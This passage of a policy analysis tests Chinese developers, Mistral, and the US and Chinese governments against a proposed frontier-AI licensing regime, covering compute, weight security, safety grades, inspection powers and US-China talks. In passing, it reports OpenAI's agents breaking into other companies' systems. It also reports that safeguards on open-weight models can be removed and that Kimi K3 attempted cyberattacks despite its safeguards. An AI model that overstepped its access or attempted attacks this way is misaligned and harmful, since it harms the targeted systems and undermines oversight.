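Chinese developers look about three years behind in training compute. Kimi K3 and Qwen3-Max appear to be in the same range as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The gap is much smaller in capability tests.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.

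The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a wider gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cyberattack skills, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, which they can't do for a test they have never seen. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

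*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. Those models built attacks that could run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated cyberattack on a company, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

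At the end of November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the latest forecast, which is for a wider gap of up to nine months.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to its questions, probably explains some of the difference between the compute gap and the capability gap. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the stronger model's owner supplies the computing power to produce those answers, which frees the Chinese developer's chips for other work. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching access methods to avoid detection. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

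China's Ministry of Commerce replied that many American companies had also distilled Chinese models. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is common, and a licensing regime would have to decide when it becomes theft. A FLOP threshold misses distillation almost entirely, because a distilled model can be dangerous even if its training used too little compute to require a license.

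Distillation also makes the gap harder to interpret. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get out of American models and smuggled hardware. Better defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed the second part. One of The Business Times' sources said these defenses contributed to GLM-5.5's delay.

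### Who publishes weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai built their reputations on open-weight models. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it within weeks. An analyst told DW that publishing the weights brings in outside programmers who test and improve the models for free, which helps companies that are short of chips.

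The larger companies publish the weights of only some of their models. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but not its strongest from 2025, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. Tencent published Hunyuan-Large but not its T1 reasoning model. ByteDance has published some smaller models but keeps its main Doubao models private.

The strict setting requires developers to keep their strongest weights private, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai fail it however well they protect their servers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could meet that requirement, but they fail because no outsider has publicly confirmed that any of them has reached SL3.

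Even the lenient setting is a problem for the six developers, because none has a known public description of how it protects its weights. Alibaba's cloud business publishes a lot about how it protects customers' data, but a licensing body would want to know who inside Alibaba can copy Qwen3-Max. Companies that publish their models still have weights to protect, because there is usually a gap between training and release, and some models are never released. If a developer trains in a rented building abroad, the weights are on someone else's premises during that gap.

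Publication does make inspection easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. A Chinese laboratory that doubted the results could download the same file and repeat the tests, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with a Claude model.

But publishing a model also lets anyone who runs it remove its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tests that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Because users can remove the refusals, CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse.

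### Safety practice

The Summer 2026 index gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F. Z.ai and DeepSeek had each got a D in the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute's breakdown shows where they lost points:

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
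| Governance | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms, where Meta got a D-, and higher than xAI overall. The reviewers praised Z.ai for being more open than its Chinese peers and for its procedures for handling incidents. They praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave.

None of the three has published a frontier safety framework, so all three fail even the lenient setting. Two of them have better grades than xAI, which passes that setting with a framework that commits it to nothing. Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent aren't in the index and have no known frameworks.

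In May 2024, Z.ai (then Zhipu) joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit, agreeing to protect unreleased weights and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The index's reviewers found no framework from Z.ai 16 months after that deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to set up safety teams, test their models and secure their infrastructure.

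Signing the Seoul commitments is not enough to pass the lenient setting for weights or safety practice if the developer has not publicly described how it carries them out. Nvidia also signed without publishing such a description, so it is still unproven on weights.

Chinese law requires companies to submit security assessments to a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. These filings are mostly private, so an index built on public documents and a company survey would miss them. One could object that the test therefore measures the wrong thing, and that its lenient setting rewards companies whose governments require publication, as California's does.

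The objection is partly right. A licensing body could rely on a confidential filing as much as a public one if its inspectors could read it, so a real regime should accept such filings. But the index took Chinese regulation into account. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the three companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment, so the grades would probably have been lower without it. They called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". The filings also deal mainly with what a chatbot may say, while a license would depend more on what a developer does when its model can help build a weapon.

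Foreign governments have done much of the public testing of Chinese models. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and its reports are more detailed than anything the companies have published about dangerous capabilities. But CAISI is part of the US government, and the United States is China's main rival. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered cost and adoption as well as security. Its findings are easier to trust where a second government took part, as Britain did with Kimi K3, or where the weights are public and others can repeat the tests.

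The strict setting also requires outside testing before release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came three weeks after the model's release. The joint report on K3 came a week after Moonshot launched the model online but four days before it planned to publish the weights. The institutes had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot could still have changed its plans, but it published the weights anyway. A license could make publishing the weights depend on such findings.

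### Results

"Unproven" again counts as a failure. Huawei is in the table because it trains models as well as making chips.

| Applicant | Compute, lenient | Compute, strict | Model weights, lenient | Model weights, strict | Safety practice, lenient | Safety practice, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Fails (publishes) | Fails | Fails (F) |
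| Alibaba | Unproven, probably passes | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Fails | Fails (D-) |
| Moonshot | Unproven, probably passes | Unproven | Unproven | Fails (publishes) | Unproven | Fails (no grade) |
| Z.ai | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Fails (publishes) | Fails | Fails (D-) |
| ByteDance | Unproven, probably passes | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Unproven | Fails (no grade) |
| Tencent | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Unproven | Fails (no grade) |
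| Huawei | Passes narrowly | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Unproven | Fails (no grade) |

At the lenient setting, documentation is the obstacle for every applicant. Alibaba could probably pass all three tests within a month by opening its training records, describing how it protects its private weights and publishing a framework. Moonshot could do the same if it were willing to disclose where its chips came from.

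The strict setting is different because developers need enough chips as well as the paperwork. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent might each gather 110,000 H100-equivalents if they made training a priority, and H200s and Huawei's chips would help. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million wouldn't cover a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but its investors, who valued it at about $65 billion in July, could pay for one. The main obstacle for Z.ai and Moonshot is renting enough chips, because the largest foreign data centers now need an American license to serve them.

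## The United States and China as home states

All 18 applicants judged so far have the United States or China as their home state. The lenient setting of the home-state test requires a government to be able to inspect its developers and stop them. The strict setting also requires it to let outsiders check its work. China has written its powers into law and mostly uses them to control what chatbots tell the public. The United States has very little law on the subject, yet in June 2026 it forced one developer's strongest models off the market and persuaded another to delay a general release.

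### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its section on frontier models deals only with cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The order also gave several agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers that join can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. They also help the government choose those partners.

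Section 3(c) seems to settle the question of licensing, since nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. According to Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the clause survived a dispute. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony but canceled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. One concern was that voluntary review would become licensing. Trump signed a revised version 12 days later that cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

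The order gives the government only weak inspection powers. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The order also doesn't cover how a developer trains a model or guards its weights before the 30-day review, so thieves could steal the weights before the review begins.

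The government's older testing agreements with developers are better suited to inspection. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 that let it evaluate their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Meta had not signed, and *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was still publicly urging it to join.

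After Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI's reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out later. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found it unclear whether the order's access program would connect to CAISI's work or run alongside it.

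### What the government did in June

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off. Export controls restrict foreigners' access, so Anthropic presumably couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones quickly enough to keep the models available to Americans. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. The shutdown was temporary, and in November Anthropic publicly released a newer model, Fable 5.2.

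OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

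### Is it already a license?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the fullest argument that the United States already has a licensing system in practice. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The order of events is important to the argument, because OpenAI agreed to a request that had no legal force two weeks after the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown what it could do to a developer.

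Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. On the day GPT-5.6 came out in limited form, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program a de facto involuntary system of preapproval.

The administration's case rests on the text, which states explicitly in Section 3(c) that no developer has to join the framework or ask for permission. OpenAI agreed to its delay. The government imposed the controls on Anthropic under a separate power, which it can use against one dangerous product without licensing a whole industry. Just Security, an online law journal, adds that a mandatory scheme would have legally required an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to create one by order alone.

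A licensing statute would face its own challenge under the First Amendment, because courts may treat some of the work of building a model as speech. It would be more likely to survive if it included clear criteria, prompt decisions and judicial review. The present arrangement has none of these, and under Section 5(c) the order creates no right that a developer could enforce.

The critics seem right about the effect. OpenAI wanted to release a model, the government asked it to wait, and it waited until the government agreed. But an arrangement like that would be of little use to other states. They would know that the American government had allowed the release, but not what it had tested or what result would have stopped the release.

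The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, a coalition of groups from left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and the White House had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. If the framework covers only closed models, it misses open releases such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which are the hardest to undo.

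The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for the strict setting because the UK AI Security Institute's testing of American models before release is the closest the United States comes to letting another government check its developers. A secret ban could end this testing, and the other members of a regime might find out only when the invitations to test stopped.

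Tillipman expects most of the pressure on developers to come through government purchasing. An agency might at first give a better score to suppliers that had taken part in the review, and later refuse bids from any that hadn't. She cites as a precedent FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, which began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and eventually got its own statute. Contractors would also pass the conditions on to their suppliers, so a developer could face them without signing a federal contract.

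The U.S. government has real influence over companies that want its business, as the leading developers do. It would have much less over Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing to sell yet, or over a company that gives its models away.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues for keeping the order's government benchmark, which can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A licensing regime could use such a benchmark if the government declassified at least the threshold and added tests for risks other than hacking.

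### Three bills

Congress could replace all this with a statute. The newsletter Transformer's December survey of the leading bills, mentioned earlier, covers three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

| Bill | Sponsor or status | What it would add | Main limit |
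| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Approval comes at release, after training |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
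| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a license because a developer would have to wait for approval. It would still leave the gap Smith described, since a developer could train a model and use it internally without approval. The SAFE AI Act would give the government stronger inspection powers, and its speed limits could affect a model before it was finished. The revised FRONTIER Act would give the government statutory authority to do roughly what it did to Anthropic in June.

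The Center for American Progress says any power to restrict a model should be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would help developers, and they would also help a licensing regime because foreign inspectors could read the written decisions that courts review.

Bills not enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028.

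### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Most of the proposals described earlier require an applicant to have its home state's support. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a developer could lose that support for reasons unrelated to compute, security or safety practice.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of defense contracts, and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. By June a court had temporarily blocked both measures.

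In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the October article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* in The Next Web. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

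The designation covers government purchasing, so Anthropic can still train models and sell them to other customers. Under a licensing regime, however, the government that calls Anthropic a security risk would also have to vouch for it to other states. Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the other tests, but it could be the only one of the three without a sponsor.

The reasoning behind the appeals ruling is more troubling for a licensing regime than the designation itself. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A military customer has grounds to worry about a supplier that can change a product during an operation. But a license would depend on that ability, because a developer must be able to correct or withdraw a released model when an inspector finds a fault.

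A presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, adds to the conflict. According to Tanner and colleagues, it orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. If a licensing regime forbade developers to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, an American company could have to choose between its license and its federal contracts. The regime would need to get the states to accept such a restriction themselves before imposing it on their companies.

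### China's filing system

China already requires something like a license, but only for public release. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. This covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

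The assessment has published pass marks. A 2024 technical standard, which China has since made a national standard, lists 31 kinds of risk. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test its model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Developers can prepare for these tests, which they can't do for the NSA's classified threshold.

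Most of the 31 risks in the assessment concern banned political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. CAISI found that kind of weakness in Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Chinese officials can also inspect a service after it opens. Under the measures, they can require the provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how workers labeled it and how the algorithms work. They can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

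Beijing used such powers on a technology company before China had any rules for chatbots. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the CAC fined Didi about $1.2 billion. Didi publicly accepted the penalty, and its app did not return to the stores until January 2023. A Chinese AI developer would be unlikely to risk the same treatment.

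The system leaves out much of what a license would cover. The measures exempt research and products that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and use it internally for a year without filing anything. The duty to file falls on whoever runs the service, so it works poorly for published weights. After Moonshot posted Kimi K3, people in other countries could run it without a Chinese provider. Chinese officials also have no authority in the foreign data centers where Chinese developers rent chips, unless the host country agrees.

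Two other sets of rules are less relevant to a license. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's data. The labels help people trace fakes but don't show what a model can do. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from a national cybersecurity standards committee, is more relevant. Its second version, also published in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework isn't legally binding, which may be one reason none of the Chinese applicants has a known safety framework of its own.

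Opponents of American licensing often cite China as a warning. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say. It also argues that if the White House vetted models before release, it could use that power to extract concessions from developers, perhaps on safety at first and later on speech.

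The warning is relevant to the home-state test because the test's lenient setting counts this veto in a government's favor. A licensing regime could limit the damage by recognizing only decisions that a government makes on agreed safety grounds, but it could not stop Beijing from using the same office and files for censorship. Amodei's plan would avoid the problem by excluding states that use AI for repression, but it would leave out the only serious rival to the American developers.

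### Whether China would admit inspectors

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international cooperation on AI than American leaders do. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. The organization would probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for innovation cooperation, which is quite different from a body that examines its members.

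A Chinese state research academy also launched an initiative in July that invites organizations around the world to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks. Shared benchmarks would help a licensing regime because an inspector in one country could repeat a test from another, but they wouldn't give inspectors access to data centers.

Chinese law would make international inspections harder. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international inspectorate might not count as either, but a company that opened its training records on that assumption would be taking a serious legal risk. Inspectors would therefore need Beijing's explicit consent. That consent would probably have to come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist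 Party, so foreign inspectors would be asking the Party for access to its own regulator's work.

The American arrangement has a similar weakness. The NSA, a spy agency, decides which American models are covered, and agencies get access to them for up to 30 days before release. A Chinese or European member of the regime would want to know whether the NSA also uses that access for intelligence work.

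China and the United States both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accept international inspections of their chemical plants under it. The US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. An AI agreement would probably have similar exceptions, which would do more damage because a government could plausibly claim a national security interest in almost every frontier model.

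### The incident channel and the "minimum guardrails"

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and by July their governments were planning what would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On the day Xi began his visit to Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

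During the visit, the two sides set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The White House did not define what counts as an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, the world learned of it from OpenAI. Nothing in the September announcement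 would have required Washington to tell Beijing about it or allowed Beijing to check OpenAI's account.

Washington and Moscow set up their Cold War hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. Some people have compared the channel to that hotline, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing how long it can take to agree on inspections.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, did not want the channel to lead anywhere similar. He wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". His statements bear directly on the strict setting, since outside inspection is a modest form of the international control he rejected.

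The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during that year's APEC summit. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said that he wouldn't allow strong regulation that would suppress the technology. Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

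The most specific result concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. His words in the same interview could also mean that the rule covers only "major" military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

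Inspectors would find this promise particularly difficult to check because a weapon that waits for a human can look identical from outside to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. The agreement also seems inconsistent with the government's position in the Pentagon dispute. When Anthropic asked its own government for a limit on autonomous weapons, the government designated the company a security risk. Months later, Trump accepted a similar limit from Xi, though with no one to enforce it.

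### Results

| State | Can it inspect? | Can it stop a developer? | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Mostly by agreement with developers | Yes, as in June 2026 | Passes narrowly | Fails; officials have rejected the idea |
| China | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes, by law | Passes | Fails; Beijing has offered no inspection |

The American pass is open to challenge, because a government that needs a company's consent to examine its model may not have the power to inspect it. Two older laws strengthen the case for a pass. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department demand records from anyone subject to export controls. If a model on a server counts as an export, as the action against Anthropic implies, this power covers every developer with foreign customers. President Biden also used the Defense Production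 Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until Trump revoked his order in January 2025. These powers are improvised, but with the CAISI agreements they are probably enough for a pass.

China qualifies more clearly than the United States on paper, but its qualification would be doubtful in practice if the licensing regime focused mainly on training, because Chinese inspectors have concentrated on the output of finished chatbots. Both governments would need to examine models earlier in development and for different risks.

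The failures at the strict setting apply to every American and Chinese applicant, so Anthropic would not qualify even if its security were confirmed at SL3. The two governments could reverse this by agreement, without buying any chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, though the White House has been urging the G20 not to create new institutions for AI.

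## Mistral, the European Union and Britain

xAI has about a million H100-equivalents and answers to a government that inspects developers mostly with their consent. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, probably has around 40,000 and answers to the European Union, which since August 2026 has had a legal right to demand access to its models. It is also easy to say where Mistral belongs. It is a French company that trains its models on its own chips in its own European data centers, so incorporation, location and control all point the same way. They don't for Google DeepMind, whose case comes at the end of this section.

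### Mistral's chips and its largest run

Mistral's strongest model, Large 4, appeared as a preview on October 6, 2026. It has 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, training took roughly two months on 4,000 chips. Counting each chip as 2.5 H100s, as before, the lower figure gives:

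- 3,800 × 2.5 = 9,500 H100-equivalents
- one H100-equivalent in 60 days = about 1.8 × 10^21 operations
- the whole run = about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is enough for the lenient setting, though not by much. The other method, which counts six operations per parameter for each token, gives some reason for caution. Large 4 would have needed about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Z.ai used for GLM-5 and slightly fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. To reach 1.7 × 10^25, it would have needed 58 trillion, which seems like a lot. The true total is probably between these two figures. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may already know it if Mistral has notified the Commission of the run.

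The strict setting is out of Mistral's reach for now. The law firm Linklaters puts Mistral's powered capacity at 44 megawatts once 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips are running at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Nvidia says 18,000 of its GB200 systems are already running for Mistral. The two figures probably overlap, since all those chips together would draw about 66 megawatts. At the rate used for OpenAI, 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 44 megawatts is about 40,000 H100-equivalents. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of Mistral's chips for eight months, and its customers need some of them. Mistral's lawyers at Gide say the site will also serve Nvidia.

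w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes Mistral's planned €4 billion program in France and Sweden, with 200 megawatts by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. At the same ratio, 200 megawatts would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the strict setting if Mistral could spare 60% of them for three months.

Mistral has already sold some of that capacity, which it hasn't built yet, in multi-year units to ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*. Under the compute test, those units would count as the buyers' compute, not Mistral's.

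In September, Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then told Euronews (2026) that the computing power Mistral owns would "grow around 100% in the next five years". Taken literally, that means doubling to 88 megawatts, less than half the target for 2027. He may have meant that Mistral would come to own 100% of the computing power it uses, since he had just said that the company planned to rely entirely on its own capacity.

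### Published weights

Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported on October 29 that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the previous flagship, Large 3, came out in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use and modify the files. Mistral therefore fails the strict weights setting for the same reason as DeepSeek and Moonshot. It is unproven at the lenient setting because there is no known public description of how it protects weights before release.

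Large 4 is a harder case than a general chatbot because Mistral sells it for security work. In one test, a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral reports a score of 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral correctly argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, but attackers also start by proving that a flaw is real.

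Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the best result it measured among open models. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because Kimi K3 scored 94% in the same comparison, and the British and American institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

A better defense is that other downloadable models are just as useful to an attacker. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and patch vulnerabilities, Large 4 scored 51%, while two open Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 57% and 56%. As long as those models are available to download, refusing Mistral a license to publish would protect very few people. This argument would no longer hold if China joined the regime and its developers had to stop publishing too.

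### Last place in the safety index

Mistral got an F in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index and came last of the nine companies. The institute listed no progress for it and recommended that it publish a full safety framework and explain its governance, improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, and engage seriously with existential safety. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them.

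Mistral has a reasonable case. The index only covers evidence up to June 3, before Large 4 existed. Between the preview and the release of the weights, Mistral gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities about three weeks with a version that had fewer restrictions and stronger cyber capabilities. That probably meets half of what the strict safety setting requires, and is more than some stronger developers have done for their open models. Meta, for example, released Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was ready.

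Mistral could also say that it isn't at the frontier. In blind code comparisons published by Mistral, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral's Large 4 in 78% of cases. A company behind the frontier has less reason to plan for losing control of a superintelligence. But Mistral reports that its gains from further training are accelerating "with no signs of saturation", and it is raising billions to catch up.

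Mistral's main argument in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* is that open weights give customers control, because they can see inside a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. Nobody could cut off a hospital running Large 4 on its own servers the way Washington cut off Anthropic's customers in June. This makes Mistral the most reassuring applicant so far for states that fear being cut off, but it would worry an inspector, because the licensing regime couldn't withdraw the model either.

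None of this explains why Mistral has no known safety framework, which its engineers could write in a few weeks. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, counts the code's safety chapter among nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks that all call for developers to write a safety framework and publish at least a summary. The AI Office may hold a framework that the public can't see, and inspectors might be able to read it, as with the confidential Chinese filings. On the public record, though, Mistral fails even the lenient safety setting.

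### What the AI Office can do

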